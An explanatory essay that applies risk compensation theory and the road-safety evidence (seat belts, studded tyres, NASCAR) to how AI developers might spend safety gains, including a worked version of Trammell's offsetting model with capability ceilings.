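# Whether risk compensation theory predicts how AI developers use safety gains

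## Three theories of what people do with added safety

Risk compensation is people's tendency to take more risk when something they use becomes safer. In 1976 Rumar and colleagues measured the speed of Swedish drivers on a curve, without the drivers noticing, and found that cars with metal-studded tyres went faster than cars without them. The drivers with studs used only part of the extra grip to go faster, so they were still less likely to skid.

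The idea is older than the tyre study. In 1938 Gibson and Crooks wrote that better brakes would not in themselves make driving safer, since a driver soon learns the shorter stopping distance and leaves less room. A decade later, Smeed agreed that there would nearly always be such a tendency, but saw no reason why accidents should always return to exactly their old number. Traffic researchers have argued about the size of the effect ever since. The same question now arises about companies that build advanced AI systems. If they respond to safety work by building or releasing riskier systems, some of that work, and possibly all of it, is wasted.

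### Counting the offset

A *safety gain* is a reduction in the harm expected from a system if people keep using it as before. *Exposure* is how much and how widely people use the system, and how much autonomy they give it. This is roughly the number of drivers and the miles they cover for a car, or the number of users and the amount the system does without a person checking for an AI system. *Offsetting* means taking more risk because the system has become safer, and the *offset share* is the fraction of the safety gain that offsetting cancels.

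Suppose an activity causes 100 units of harm a year and a new device should cut this to 60, a safety gain of 40. People then change their behaviour, and harm falls only to 80. They have lost 20 of the 40 units, so the offset share is 20/40, or 0.5. If harm had stayed at 100, the offset share would be 1. If it had risen to 110, the offset share would be 50/40, or 1.25. Any value above 1 is a *backfire*, meaning that the device has increased harm.

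This way of counting comes from Leonard Evans, a traffic-safety researcher, who introduced it in the journal *Human Factors* in 1985. Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, writes it as

actual change = (1 + *f*) × expected change,

where *f* is a feedback parameter for the way road users respond. In the example, 20 = (1 + *f*) × 40, so *f* = −0.5. The offset share is simply −*f*. Evans's parameter can also be positive, when a safety measure makes people more careful and harm falls by more than the engineers expected.

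| Harm after the device (100 before, 60 expected) | Evans's *f* | Offset share | A case that Evans places in this range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +0.25 | −0.25 | Possibly the US speed limit of 55 mph in 1974: crash rates also fell on roads that it did not affect |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | Protective beams inside car doors, which most drivers do not know about |
| 80 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Studded tyres |
| 100 | −1 | 1 | Compulsory vehicle inspection, for which researchers had found no sign of a benefit |
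| 120 | −1.5 | 1.5 | Painted pedestrian crossings |

The numbers in the table only illustrate the arithmetic, because Evans sorted his cases into ranges and thought the data too uncertain for exact values. The crossings example comes from a count by Herms, who found that over five years drivers hit 177 pedestrians at 400 painted crossings and 31 at 400 unpainted ones. More people walked across the painted ones, but the rate per pedestrian was still about twice as high. Evans's explanation is that the paint made pedestrians feel safer than the drivers' behaviour justified.

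That explanation is plausible, but the count cannot confirm it. Evans disliked the term "risk compensation" because it assumes a cause, and preferred "human behavior feedback", which only describes a result. The offset share doesn't identify a cause either. When harm falls by less than engineers expected, people may have taken more risk, or the device may have been less effective than the engineers thought.

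### Peltzman, Wilde and Reason

Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, treated a higher chance of dying as the price a driver pays for speed and thrills. A device that makes crashes less deadly lowers that price, so the driver takes more of both. Peltzman (1975) argued in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* that US safety rules for cars had lowered the cost of an accident in this way and so led to an offsetting response. His theory doesn't predict how large the response will be. As Vrolix (2006) explains in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, the driver may well end up safer than before, but less safe than the device alone would have made him. In the example, harm could settle at 62 or at 95, depending on how much drivers value extra speed. Peltzman found something close to a full offset in his own data, in work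 he calls "primitive" in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*. He adds there that his critics accept the basic theory but dispute the magnitude.

In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, the psychologist Gerald Wilde (1982) made the much stronger claim that a population's accident rate ultimately depends on one factor, the *target level of risk*, meaning the risk that people accept in exchange for what they get from an activity. People compare the risk they perceive with their target and adjust their behaviour until the two match, much as a thermostat holds the temperature of a room. On this theory, harm in the example returns to 100 once people have learned what the device does, and the offset share is 1. Only a change in the target, for instance through rewards for accident-free work, brings a lasting improvement. Evans considered the theory refuted because most of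 the 24 comparisons he had collected gave an *f* other than −1.

Wilde's account in the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) includes a thought experiment in which the offset share depends on what one counts. A company invents a cigarette that is half as deadly as existing ones and otherwise identical. Smokers, who had held back only out of concern for their health, now smoke twice as many. Deaths per cigarette halve and deaths per smoker stay the same, but total deaths from smoking rise because fewer people quit and more start. (Wilde expects people to compensate by dropping other unhealthy habits.) The offset share is therefore 0 per cigarette, 1 per smoker, and above 1 for smoking deaths in the whole population. Similarly, an AI company could truthfully report that its system gives fewer dangerous answers per million requests while the total number of dangerous answers grows. The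 total is the right thing to count because it is what matters to the public.

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, looked at firms, whereas Peltzman and Wilde had looked at individuals. His *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997) describes how an organization divides its money, staff and attention between *production*, the output it exists to deliver, and *protection*, the measures that keep this output from hurting anyone. *Meeting Professor James Reason CBE* (2012), a safety professional's notes on Reason, records his picture of business as a delicate balance between the two. Managers see the results of production every week but see nothing happen when protection works, so they are tempted to turn any spare protection into more production.

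Safety gains can erode without anyone deciding to give them up. *Achieving a safe culture* (Reason, 1998) describes how, in industries with few accidents, people take safe outcomes for granted while production demands continue, and managers leave known weaknesses unrepaired. Shortly before Barings Bank collapsed, its London managers noticed that tens of millions of pounds were missing from the Singapore office's accounts. The group treasurer later admitted that something else had always been more pressing. Applied to the example, Reason's account implies a different path from Wilde's. Expected harm drops to 60 when the device arrives, rises slowly during the years with few accidents, and probably drops again after an accident frightens everyone. Reason doesn't say how fast harm rises or at what level it must stop.

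### How an AI developer can spend a safety gain

A company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind first trains a model. Software adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts text well, and further training shapes its answers, for instance by rewarding the ones that people prefer. Staff test the model for usefulness and for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers. The company then releases it as a public application, as a service on which other firms build products, or as a file that anyone can download. It also adds *safeguards*, measures that limit the harm a released system can do: filters that block dangerous requests, monitors that flag suspicious activity, and restrictions on who may use which feature.

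A safety gain can come at any of these steps. Suppose the company builds a filter that blocks far more requests for help with fraud than the old one did. If nothing else changes, fraud with the company's system falls. But the company now has some room, and it can use the room in several ways:

- It can release sooner, by shortening the tests on its next model in the belief that the filter will stop whatever the tests miss.
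- It can release something more capable, a model that it would have judged too risky to offer with the old filter.
- It can allow more autonomy or wider access. The system might make payments without a person approving each one, or a feature that only vetted customers had might open to everybody.
- It can cut other safety work, for example by moving the team that investigated fraud by hand to another job.

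When new protection leads a company to cut other safety work, economists call the cut *crowding out*. Risk compensation, in the strict sense, covers only changes in what the company builds, when it releases the product and how far it lets people use it. Crowding out and risk compensation both add harm back, and the offset share can count both. The device in the earlier example should reduce harm from 100 to 60. If harm rises in proportion to use, a company that keeps all its safety work but lets use grow by a third ends at 80. A company that holds use constant but drops older safeguards worth 20 units also ends at 80.

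The offset share is 0.5 in both cases, but the difference between them matters to outsiders. When use grows, customers get something in return for the added risk, whereas a cut in safety work mostly saves the company money. Evidence of growing use is found in release dates and usage figures, while evidence of cuts is found in budgets and staff lists. Crowding out is a particular worry for researchers outside the companies, since a method they publish may replace work that a company would have paid for itself.

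Added risk offsets a safety gain only if the company takes that risk because of the gain. If the company would have released the more capable model on the same day with the old filter, the new filter has reduced harm by its full amount. This causal link is much harder to establish for a company than for Rumar's drivers, because there is no otherwise identical company with the old filter to compare it with.

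### Drivers and AI developers

Peltzman and Wilde had in mind people who bear much of the risk themselves and regularly hear about accidents. A driver who takes a curve too fast may die in the crash, and most people know someone who has crashed. Reason's theory is closer to an AI company's situation because it distinguishes accidents in which the person at fault is often also the victim from *organizational accidents*, which are rare, have many causes and can devastate people who had no part in them. AI development still differs in some way from the settings of all three theories.

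Most of the harm from an AI system falls on people outside the company that developed it. When a criminal uses the system to defraud a pensioner, the company loses something only if the case leads to a lawsuit, a fine or bad publicity. Peltzman's driver weighs speed against the risk to his own life, whereas the company weighs revenue against only the part of other people's losses that it bears. But a company that hardly worried about the harm was not holding back because of it, so a safety gain gives it little reason to change its behavior. The company therefore won't necessarily offset more of a safety gain than the driver does.

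AI companies also have no visible target level of risk. Even for drivers, Vrolix reports, critics complain that Wilde never explained in detail how people set their targets or how researchers could measure them. The many people in an AI company disagree about how much danger is acceptable, and they have no instrument to measure the current danger.

Unlike a commuter who slows down, an AI developer that waits may lose customers and staff to a rival that did not. Motor racing may therefore be a better comparison than commuting. Evans calculates that drivers in the Indianapolis 500 died at 1,400 times the average rate per mile on ordinary roads, and he finds it implausible that the same processes, merely scaled down, govern normal driving. If he is right, findings about commuters may be a poor guide to competitions in which a small lead matters a great deal.

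Finally, developers may not see the worst harm until a catastrophe. They see plenty of small failures, such as wrong answers and petty fraud. A large attack using AI, or a system that its operators can no longer control, would be rare, and the first instance could be catastrophic. Wilde's theory depends on people noticing the accident rate and correcting their behaviour. Without accidents, they have little evidence to guide that correction, and Reason remarks that the rarity of bad events makes it very easy not to be afraid.

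Evans wrote in his review that he knew of no safety change invisible to road users that had produced a measurable response, while changes that drivers can feel, such as better brakes, very likely produce one. AI developers always know about the safeguards they build and test, but they know far less about the danger that remains. Evans's review therefore suggests that offsetting by AI developers could be stronger.

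## Peltzman's model of offsetting and the evidence from cars

In Peltzman's model, a driver accepts more danger in exchange for more *driving intensity*, which covers driving faster, overtaking, rolling through stop signs and anything else that saves time or gives a thrill. He increases intensity until a little more would no longer be worth the extra danger. A safety feature such as a seat belt makes each increase less deadly, so he drives more intensely until a further increase is again not worth the danger.

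LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, a chapter of an online economics textbook, works through an example with deliberately unrealistic numbers. Driving intensity equals the car's safety multiplied by the accident risk the driver accepts, and his satisfaction is (1 − risk) × intensity. In a car with a safety of 1, satisfaction is (1 − risk) × risk, which is highest at a risk of 0.5. In a car that is twice as safe, satisfaction is (1 − risk) × 2 × risk, which is also highest at 0.5. The driver therefore doubles his intensity and runs the same risk as before, so the offset share is 1. An engineer would have expected him to keep his intensity at 0.5, which would have halved his risk to 0.25.

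This result depends on the formula for satisfaction, in which a safer car doubles satisfaction at every level of risk and so can't change which level is best. Suppose another driver's satisfaction is intensity − intensity²/2 − risk/2, so he wouldn't want an intensity above 1 even if driving were perfectly safe. In the first car he also chooses an intensity of 0.5 and a risk of 0.5. In the safer car he chooses an intensity of 0.75, and his risk falls only half as much as the engineer expected, to 0.375. Both drivers fit Peltzman's theory, so the size of the offset has to be measured.

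David Henderson, an economist who attended the workshop where Peltzman first presented his results, recalls on Econlib that he once slowed from 65 or 70 miles per hour to 55 while his daughter, then about seven, took off her belt to fetch a book from the back of the car. He also told Peltzman that driving faster benefits the driver by saving time. But Peltzman was asking whether the law had reduced deaths, as intended, not whether its benefits exceeded its costs. The offset share likewise counts only harm.

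### Why pedestrians matter to the argument

A seat belt protects the person wearing it but not pedestrians. Peltzman's model assumes that drivers consider only their own risk of dying, so it predicts that belted drivers will go faster and kill more pedestrians, even if people in cars are safer overall. Suppose that 100 people die on the roads each year, 80 in cars and 20 on foot, and that a belt halves the chance that a crash kills someone in the car.

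| Deaths a year | Before belts | Belts, same driving | Belts, 25% more crashes | Belts, 67% more crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In cars | 80 | 40 | 50 | 67 |
| On foot | 20 | 20 | 25 | 33 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 75 | 100 |
| Offset share | | 0 | 0.375 | 1 |

The row for pedestrians makes the theory testable. If belts were simply weaker than engineers thought, pedestrian deaths would stay at 20. A rise above 20 suggests that people are driving differently. The test doesn't work for devices that also protect pedestrians, such as better brakes.

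### The 1975 estimate and its critics

Peltzman studied the safety devices that US law required in new cars from the mid-1960s, including seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windshields, padded instrument panels and dual brakes. Engineering studies implied that 20 per cent more people would have died each year without them. According to Vrolix, Peltzman used US accident data from 1947 to 1972 and an equation that explained the death rate by income, the cost of accidents, alcohol, the number of young drivers, speed and a trend over time. He projected from the years before regulation what the death rate would have been without it, and compared this with the actual rate.

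He found no gap between them, and so concluded that the offset was "virtually complete". The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) opens with his remark that this was the result he could state most confidently. In his data over time, deaths in cars fell while pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents rose, much as in the last column of the table. This shift didn't appear when he compared places instead of years.

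The estimate depends on the accuracy of the projection, which rests on nineteen yearly figures from 1947 to 1965. That is very few for an equation with six explanatory variables. Joksch and Peltzman (1976) argued about this in *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*. Joksch rebuilt the equations for the yearly data and found them too unstable to support any forecast. He also thought Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important ones.

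In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Leon Robertson (1977) criticised both Peltzman's theory of the driver and his statistics. He objected that Peltzman relied on overall trends in deaths and ignored studies of what belts and stronger cars did in actual crashes. He also thought Peltzman had failed to treat motorcycles properly, because if more people ride them, more people die outside cars even if no car driver has changed his behaviour. When Robertson corrected for this and removed proxy variables he considered misleading, he found that regulation had reduced deaths.

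Robertson then did a much larger study, *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (1981), using records of 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes from 1975 to 1978. He compared death rates per mile for cars built under different rules, allowing for the cars' type and age, and estimated that the federal standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths in those four years. Cars built to the standards also hit and killed somewhat fewer pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists per mile, the opposite of what Peltzman's model predicts. This is the strongest evidence against a full offset, although people who chose regulated cars may already have been more careful drivers.

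Other estimates of lives saved can't test Peltzman's claim that drivers of safer cars crash more often, because they assume it is false. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, used crash records from North Carolina to estimate that the standards of 1965 to 1970 had saved about 28,230 lives by 1974. It assumed that cars of every model year crash in proportion to their numbers on the road.

Economists then repeated Peltzman's exercise with better data, and most found a smaller offset:

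- Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, extended the data to 1981 and added the share of driving on rural roads and motorways, the share of truck traffic and the average weight of cars. They found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to cancel the lives saved in cars.
- Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's own model on a richer data set and found "little or no evidence" of offsetting.
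- Chirinko and Harper (1992), in *Buckle-Up or Slow-Down?*, found an offset large enough to matter, though they could not measure it precisely. They also found that the mathematical form of the equation made a considerable difference to the result.

Garbacz later reached a different conclusion. Vrolix reports that Garbacz's study of New Zealand from 1960 to 1985 used the share of people who actually wore belts, and found that belts had only about half as much effect on all road deaths as on deaths in cars. Garbacz attributed the difference to offsetting. If he measured effects in percentages, some of the difference would appear even without offsetting, since the total includes pedestrians, whom belts never protected. But in American data for 1987, he also found more deaths outside cars in states with belt laws.

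Two studies of seat belt laws, both in Vrolix's review, show the pattern that Peltzman predicted. After Britain made belts compulsory in 1983, Harvey and Durbin found 23 per cent fewer casualties among car drivers, but 7.8 per cent more deaths among pedestrians and 13.4 per cent more among cyclists, though they were cautious about the cause. Evans and Graham (the economist William Evans, not the traffic researcher Leonard Evans) compared all 50 American states from 1975 to 1987 and found that the laws reduced deaths in cars by about 8 per cent. In states where the police could fine people for not wearing a belt only after stopping them for something else, deaths rose by 8.7 per cent among pedestrians and 14.3 per cent among cyclists. Because pedestrians and cyclists are smaller groups than car occupants, these increases are compatible with a net saving of lives.

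Peltzman's original figure has not held up well. His colleague Randall Kroszner writes in Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* that Peltzman accepted criticisms of his use of data and that belts did save lives, although reckless driving offset part of the benefit. Most of these studies fit an offset share above 0 but well below 1. Robertson's finding that pedestrian deaths fell does not, and nobody has explained why his result differs from those of the belt-law studies.

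### Why the effect is so hard to measure

Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, argue that most research on car safety can't detect offsetting. Crash tests use dummies, which can't respond to a safer car by driving faster. Police reports cover real drivers, but only those who crashed, and they don't distinguish drivers who crashed because wearing a seat belt made them careless from drivers who crashed for other reasons.

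Suppose that of 10,000 drivers without belts, 100 crash and 10 die, and that of 10,000 drivers with belts, 160 crash and 8 die. In police crash files, 10 per cent of the unbelted drivers and 5 per cent of the belted drivers died, so belts appear to halve deaths. But deaths among all belted drivers were only 20 per cent lower than among all unbelted drivers. No statistical analysis of the police files alone can recover this figure, because they leave out drivers who didn't crash.

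Maheshri and Winston prefer to compare total deaths across states that introduced belt laws in different years, since these totals cover everyone on the road. Studies using crash tests and police data typically find that belts reduce deaths by 40 to 60 per cent, while the state comparisons find a reduction of about 10 per cent. Maheshri and Winston attribute the difference to the first group of studies looking only at crashes and ignoring changes in behaviour.

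But the difference doesn't measure offsetting. Cautious people are more likely to buckle up, so belts look more effective in police records than they are, even if nobody drives differently because of a belt. A law also can't deliver the full benefit of belts when many people ignore it, as roughly a third of American motorists still did in 1995. As further support, the two economists point out that belt use rose from about 70 to 92 per cent between 2000 and 2023 while deaths fell by only 2 per cent, and they find it hard to name another change that could have hidden a large benefit. But Americans also drove more miles for most of that period, and LibreTexts mentions a plausible explanation, drivers looking at their phones.

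### Racing drivers

Car racing removes some of these difficulties. NASCAR, the main American stock car series, requires the same safety equipment in every car, mostly avoids racing in the wet, and records every crash. Russell Sobel told Insurance Journal, in *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007), that he could watch "the same drivers, on the same tracks" respond to safer cars. In *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, Sobel and Nesbit (2007) studied races from 1972 to 1993, according to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015), and found that drivers crashed more often as cars became safer. Despite the Insurance Journal headline, the safety gains did not backfire as this report defines it, because the drivers' chance of injury still fell, as the New Zealand Initiative notes in *Does society's suppression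 of risk actually increase risk-taking behaviour?*

Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied the rule that drivers must wear a head and neck restraint. In a passage that Econlib quotes, they say that the rule almost completely eliminated serious injuries to drivers and increased the number of accidents per race. The risk to spectators and to the crews who service the cars also rose. These people are like the pedestrians in Peltzman's model, because the restraint does not protect them and more cars crash near them.

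Andrew Maness studied 662 NASCAR races from 1994 to 2013. According to the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2014), he found that a 10 per cent improvement in driver safety raised recklessness by up to 3.8 per cent. If crashes rise in proportion to recklessness, injuries fall by about 6.6 per cent instead of 10, an offset share of about a third. The offset looks larger in Formula One. Joel Potter's *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* (2011) finds that safety changes from 1963 to 1973 had no effect, on average, on the number of driver casualties, an offset share of 1.

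These studies come closer to isolating the response than any study of public roads, but a racing series also changes its engines, tracks and prize money over twenty years, and any of these can affect how often cars crash. Racing drivers are also unusual people, and they have far more to gain than commuters from saving a few tenths of a second. Their response is good evidence that offsetting exists, but it doesn't reliably show how large the effect is among commuters.

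### When offsets are large

Ordinary drivers and racing drivers differ in ways that James Hedlund, a specialist in injury prevention, tried to put in order. Hedlund reviewed the evidence for and against risk compensation in a lecture that the journal *Injury Prevention* published in 2000. Vrolix sets out his four conditions, each of which he phrased as a rule for when people will *not* compensate:

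- They don't easily notice the measure.
- The measure doesn't affect them, either in how they perform the task or in how safe they feel.
- They have no motive to change their behaviour.
- Someone else controls their behaviour tightly.

Studded tyres meet none of these conditions. The driver feels the extra grip, can take curves differently because of it, wants to get home, and is not being watched. Beams inside car doors meet the first condition, so drivers are unlikely to respond to them. A racing driver knows what his restraint does and can win money by following the next car more closely. The rules govern his car in detail but let him decide how closely to follow. Someone commuting in a seat belt would gain a few minutes by driving faster, and the speed limit provides some control, though Hedlund thought the police enforce most traffic laws too loosely to constrain drivers much.

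Hedlund's index isn't numerical, and it doesn't show how much of one condition makes up for a lack of another. Rune Elvik, another road-safety researcher, proposed a more specific list, which Vrolix also describes. Elvik argued that people are more likely to respond to a safety measure if they were already holding back because of the danger. For example, drivers who slowed down because a road was narrow would speed up when the council widened it. He also expected more offsetting of devices that prevent crashes, such as anti-lock brakes, than of devices that reduce injuries, such as airbags, since drivers can feel better brakes every day but don't feel an airbag until they crash. Several studies in Vrolix's review support this, including one by Sagberg and colleagues in 1997. Reviews of the evidence on other devices remain mixed. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*,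 a study of Israeli police records, cites one experiment in which male cyclists rode faster with a helmet and female cyclists didn't, and another in which helmets had no effect on speed.

Drivers sometimes also offset the benefits of devices that only reduce injuries. Maheshri and Winston cite their earlier work with Fred Mannering, which found that riskier driving appeared to offset the benefits of early airbags as well as those of anti-lock brakes. NASCAR's head-and-neck restraint also does nothing to prevent crashes, and drivers crashed more once they had to wear it. Drivers are more likely to offset a device's benefits when they can feel it working, but if they have enough to gain, knowing what it does can be sufficient.

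## How much of a safety gain an AI developer would spend: a worked model

The evidence from commuters and racing drivers gives no figure for how much of a safety gain an AI developer would offset by taking more risk. In *Notes on risk compensation*, the economist Philip Trammell (2024) modeled a single developer that weighs the benefits of a more capable system against the chance that the system causes an existential catastrophe. He examined what makes offsetting large or small, and did not claim that AI developers offset a lot. He found that extra safety work can make a catastrophe more likely even if the developer understands the danger perfectly.

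### The developer's choice

The model has three quantities:

- *C*, capability, covers both how capable the system is and how widely people use it. At *C* = 0 the developer has the most capable system that carries no risk of catastrophe, so harmless uses of AI don't count against it. One unit of *C* is whatever adds one unit to the developer's benefit.
- *S*, safety work, is the work that other people have already done when the developer chooses *C*.
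- *k* is the value that the developer places on life without the system, on a scale where a catastrophe has the value 0.

The chance of survival is *P* = exp(−*C*/*S*). This is 1 when *C* is 0, falls as capability rises, and rises with safety work. If the world survives, the developer gets *C* + *k*, so its expected benefit is *P* × (*C* + *k*). With *k* = 1, its options look like this:

| Capability *C* | Survival, *S* = 2 | Expected benefit, *S* = 2 | Survival, *S* = 4 | Expected benefit, *S* = 4 |
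|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.61 | **1.21** | 0.78 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 1.10 | 0.61 | 1.82 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.47 | **1.89** |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 1.84 |

With 2 units of safety work, the developer chooses a capability of 1, and the chance of catastrophe is 39 per cent. With 4 units, it chooses a capability of 3, and the chance rises to 53 per cent. If it had kept capability at 1, the chance would have fallen to 22 per cent. The offset share is therefore about 1.8, because the extra capability adds 31 percentage points of risk and the extra safety work alone would have removed 17.

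In general, the developer chooses *C* = *S* − *k*. A small increase in capability raises its benefit at a proportional rate of 1/(*C* + *k*) and lowers the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1/*S*, and the developer stops where the two rates are equal. The developer in the example has made no mistake, since its expected benefit rises from 1.21 to 1.89. Only people who care more about survival than the developer does have reason to object.

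The size of the offset depends on *k*:

| Value of life without the system | Survival, *S* = 2 | Survival, *S* = 4 | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 (better than a catastrophe) | 0.61 | 0.47 | 1.8 |
| *k* = 0 (as bad as a catastrophe) | 0.37 | 0.37 | 1 |
| *k* = −1 (worse than a catastrophe) | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.75 |

The middle row matches the textbook driver who ran the same risk in every car. The top row is probably the realistic one, because most people would rather live without advanced AI than die. It is also the row where safety work backfires. A developer with something to lose is cautious while little safety work exists, and with *k* = 1 it builds nothing risky until *S* exceeds 1. As safety work accumulates, it becomes less cautious, and its chance of survival falls toward 0.37, which is always the chance for a developer with nothing to lose. The cautious developer is still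 the safer of the two at every level of safety work.

### Safety work as a cut in the price of capability

Trammell explains the result with a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes. Suppose a government pays for better carrot farming and carrots become cheaper. The shopper will probably buy more carrots. If she wants a fixed mix for a stew, she also spends some of the savings on potatoes, but if either vegetable will do, she buys fewer potatoes.

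In the model, the developer values both capability and survival, and safety work lets it have more capability at the same chance of survival. At *S* = 2, a capability of 1 goes with a survival chance of 0.61, and at *S* = 4, a capability of 2 goes with the same chance. When *k* is 0, the developer uses the whole safety gain this way, so its capability doubles and its survival chance stays the same. When *k* is positive, more capability can partly make up for a lower survival chance, so the developer raises capability further and its survival chance falls.

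Some safety work instead reduces how much capability a developer must give up for a given gain in the chance of survival, because it helps more at low capability than at high capability. Suppose a monitoring method works well on the model a company is about to release but fails on the much stronger model it is afraid to release. The method makes the planned release safer and gives the company no new reason to release the stronger model. Trammell would therefore prefer such work, other things being equal. He also gives a reason to work on later systems instead. Companies already put a lot of effort into the systems they are about to release, so outside work on later systems is less likely to replace work the companies would have done themselves.

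### The capability ceiling

So far the developer has always wanted more capability if it could have it safely. In practice, building and running larger systems costs money, and at some point the extra customers no longer cover the cost. The *capability ceiling* is the most capable or widely deployed system that a developer would choose if safety were no concern. Suppose it is 3:

| Safety work *S* | Capability chosen | Chance of survival | Chance of survival without a ceiling |
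|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 12 | 3 | 0.78 | 0.40 |

From *S* = 4 on, the developer has all the capability it wants and can't spend any more safety work, so the offset share falls to 0. As safety work increases, the chance of survival falls from 1.00 to 0.47 and then climbs slowly. It takes about 300 units of safety work to bring it back to 0.99. Going from 2 to 4 units makes the world more dangerous, but going straight from 2 to 12 makes it safer, with an offset share of 0.45.

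Trammell's example of the U shape is aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would use them and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Early safety work therefore increased the number of crashes by making flying popular. Later work greatly reduced the number of crashes per flight, because flying recklessly would have gained little beyond slightly cheaper tickets and a few minutes saved on the safety video. But his figure for the later period is per flight, and safer aeroplanes also attract more passengers, so the number of deaths needn't have fallen as much as the rate.

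Heroin is his example of an activity far below its ceiling. People apparently enjoy it more than alcohol but use it much less, presumably because it is so dangerous. It is also illegal and frowned upon, which he thinks is largely a result of the danger. Heroin currently kills fewer people than alcohol does. He expects that if a chemist made it exactly as safe as alcohol, it would eventually become more popular than alcohol is now and kill more people than alcohol does now. This is a guess, so it illustrates a backfire but isn't evidence that one would happen.

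The sudden switch at *S* = 4, from a backfire to no offset at all, looks artificial, and Trammell is suspicious of it himself. He expects that even a developer close to its ceiling would respond a little, just as pilots would probably become very slightly more careless if aeroplanes became 1 per cent safer. A smoother example bears him out. Keep *k* = 1, but let a capability of *c* bring a benefit of 2*c* − *c*²/3, which also peaks at 3 but flattens out on the way. The developer then chooses as follows:

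| Safety work *S* | Capability chosen | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 0.65 |
| 12 | 2.5 | 0.81 |
| 24 | 2.75 | 0.89 |

The offset share is now 0.73 for going from 2 to 4 units of safety work and 0.1 for going from 12 to 24. Safety work backfires only while the developer is below 1, a third of its ceiling. The exact fraction depends on the formula, but the backfire is much milder when benefits flatten out early. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) models how much existential risk a whole society would accept in exchange for growth, and its results also depend heavily on how quickly benefits flatten out. In that model, society accepts a great deal of risk if every doubling of income is worth the same to people, and less if the value of extra income falls off faster.

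The offset is therefore large only when fear of harm holds the developer well below its capability ceiling. This is close to Elvik's rule for road users. Trammell thinks this condition also explains much of the difference between racing and ordinary driving.

Outsiders can partly check the condition for an AI company by working out what it would do if the danger disappeared tomorrow. A new safeguard is likely to change the company's plans if it would then release a much stronger model or open restricted features to everyone, but would have little effect on them if it has already released the best product it can build and is short of chips or customers.

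### Are developers holding back?

A commenter on Trammell's post objected in 2024 that the condition did not hold for AI. He saw no "meaningful restraint" in the industry and thought the world might go on at nearly full speed until it ended in disaster or success. If he is right, developers have no caution to give up, so safety work makes the world safer.

The commenter thought it possible that everyone would one day hold back, and that earlier safety work would then make developers less worried and less restrained. But he argued that much of the danger in that world would come from whichever developer underestimated the risk most and pressed ahead alone. Much technical safety work also teaches people how dangerous the systems are, which brings their estimates of the risk closer together. So the work that weakens restraint might also protect against the least worried developer.

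Trammell agreed that developers were not holding back much, and added to his post that he didn't know whether offsetting was a big issue for AI. He expected this to change once companies could build systems that would bring enormous benefits if they worked but cause a disaster if they didn't. Developers would then stay far below their ceilings, so more safety work could release a lot of capability. He gladly accepted the point about information. A test that reveals a danger gives a developer a reason to be careful, and the worry about offsetting is a reason to do more work of this kind.

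Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (November 2026), drawing on more than two dozen sources, that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Together with that year's limited releases and pauses, this suggests that fear of harm now keeps both companies below their ceilings for their strongest models, which weakens the 2024 objection. However, some of the restraint was not the companies' own choice, since OpenAI restricted a new model in June at the Trump administration's request (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). Companies also usually have unfinished models that are better than their products, even without safety concerns.

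### Misperceived safety

The developer in the model knows exactly how much protection a unit of safety work provides, but many safety researchers believe real companies underestimate the danger. Trammell shows that underestimating it can make offsetting stronger or weaker, or leave it about the same, depending on the kind of mistake.

If a developer with *k* = 1 always believes safety work is twice as effective as it is, it chooses *C* = 2*S* − 1. At *S* = 2 it picks a capability of 3, compared with 1 for a developer with accurate beliefs, and the chance of survival is 0.22 instead of 0.61. At *S* = 4 it picks 7, and the chance falls to 0.17. The overconfidence makes the world far more dangerous, but doubling the safety work lowers survival whether or not the developer is overconfident.

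If the developer misjudges its safety work by a constant factor, the direction of the effect stays the same. Offsetting is stronger when the developer believes that each addition to safety work achieves more than it does. Suppose the developer treats 2 units of safety work as 4, and 4 units as 16. When the safety work doubles from 2 units to 4, the developer raises capability from 3 to 15, and the chance of survival falls from 0.22 to 0.02. A sceptical developer that treats 2 units as 1.4, and 4 units as 2, raises capability only from 0.4 to 1, and the chance of survival hardly changes, from 0.81 to 0.78.

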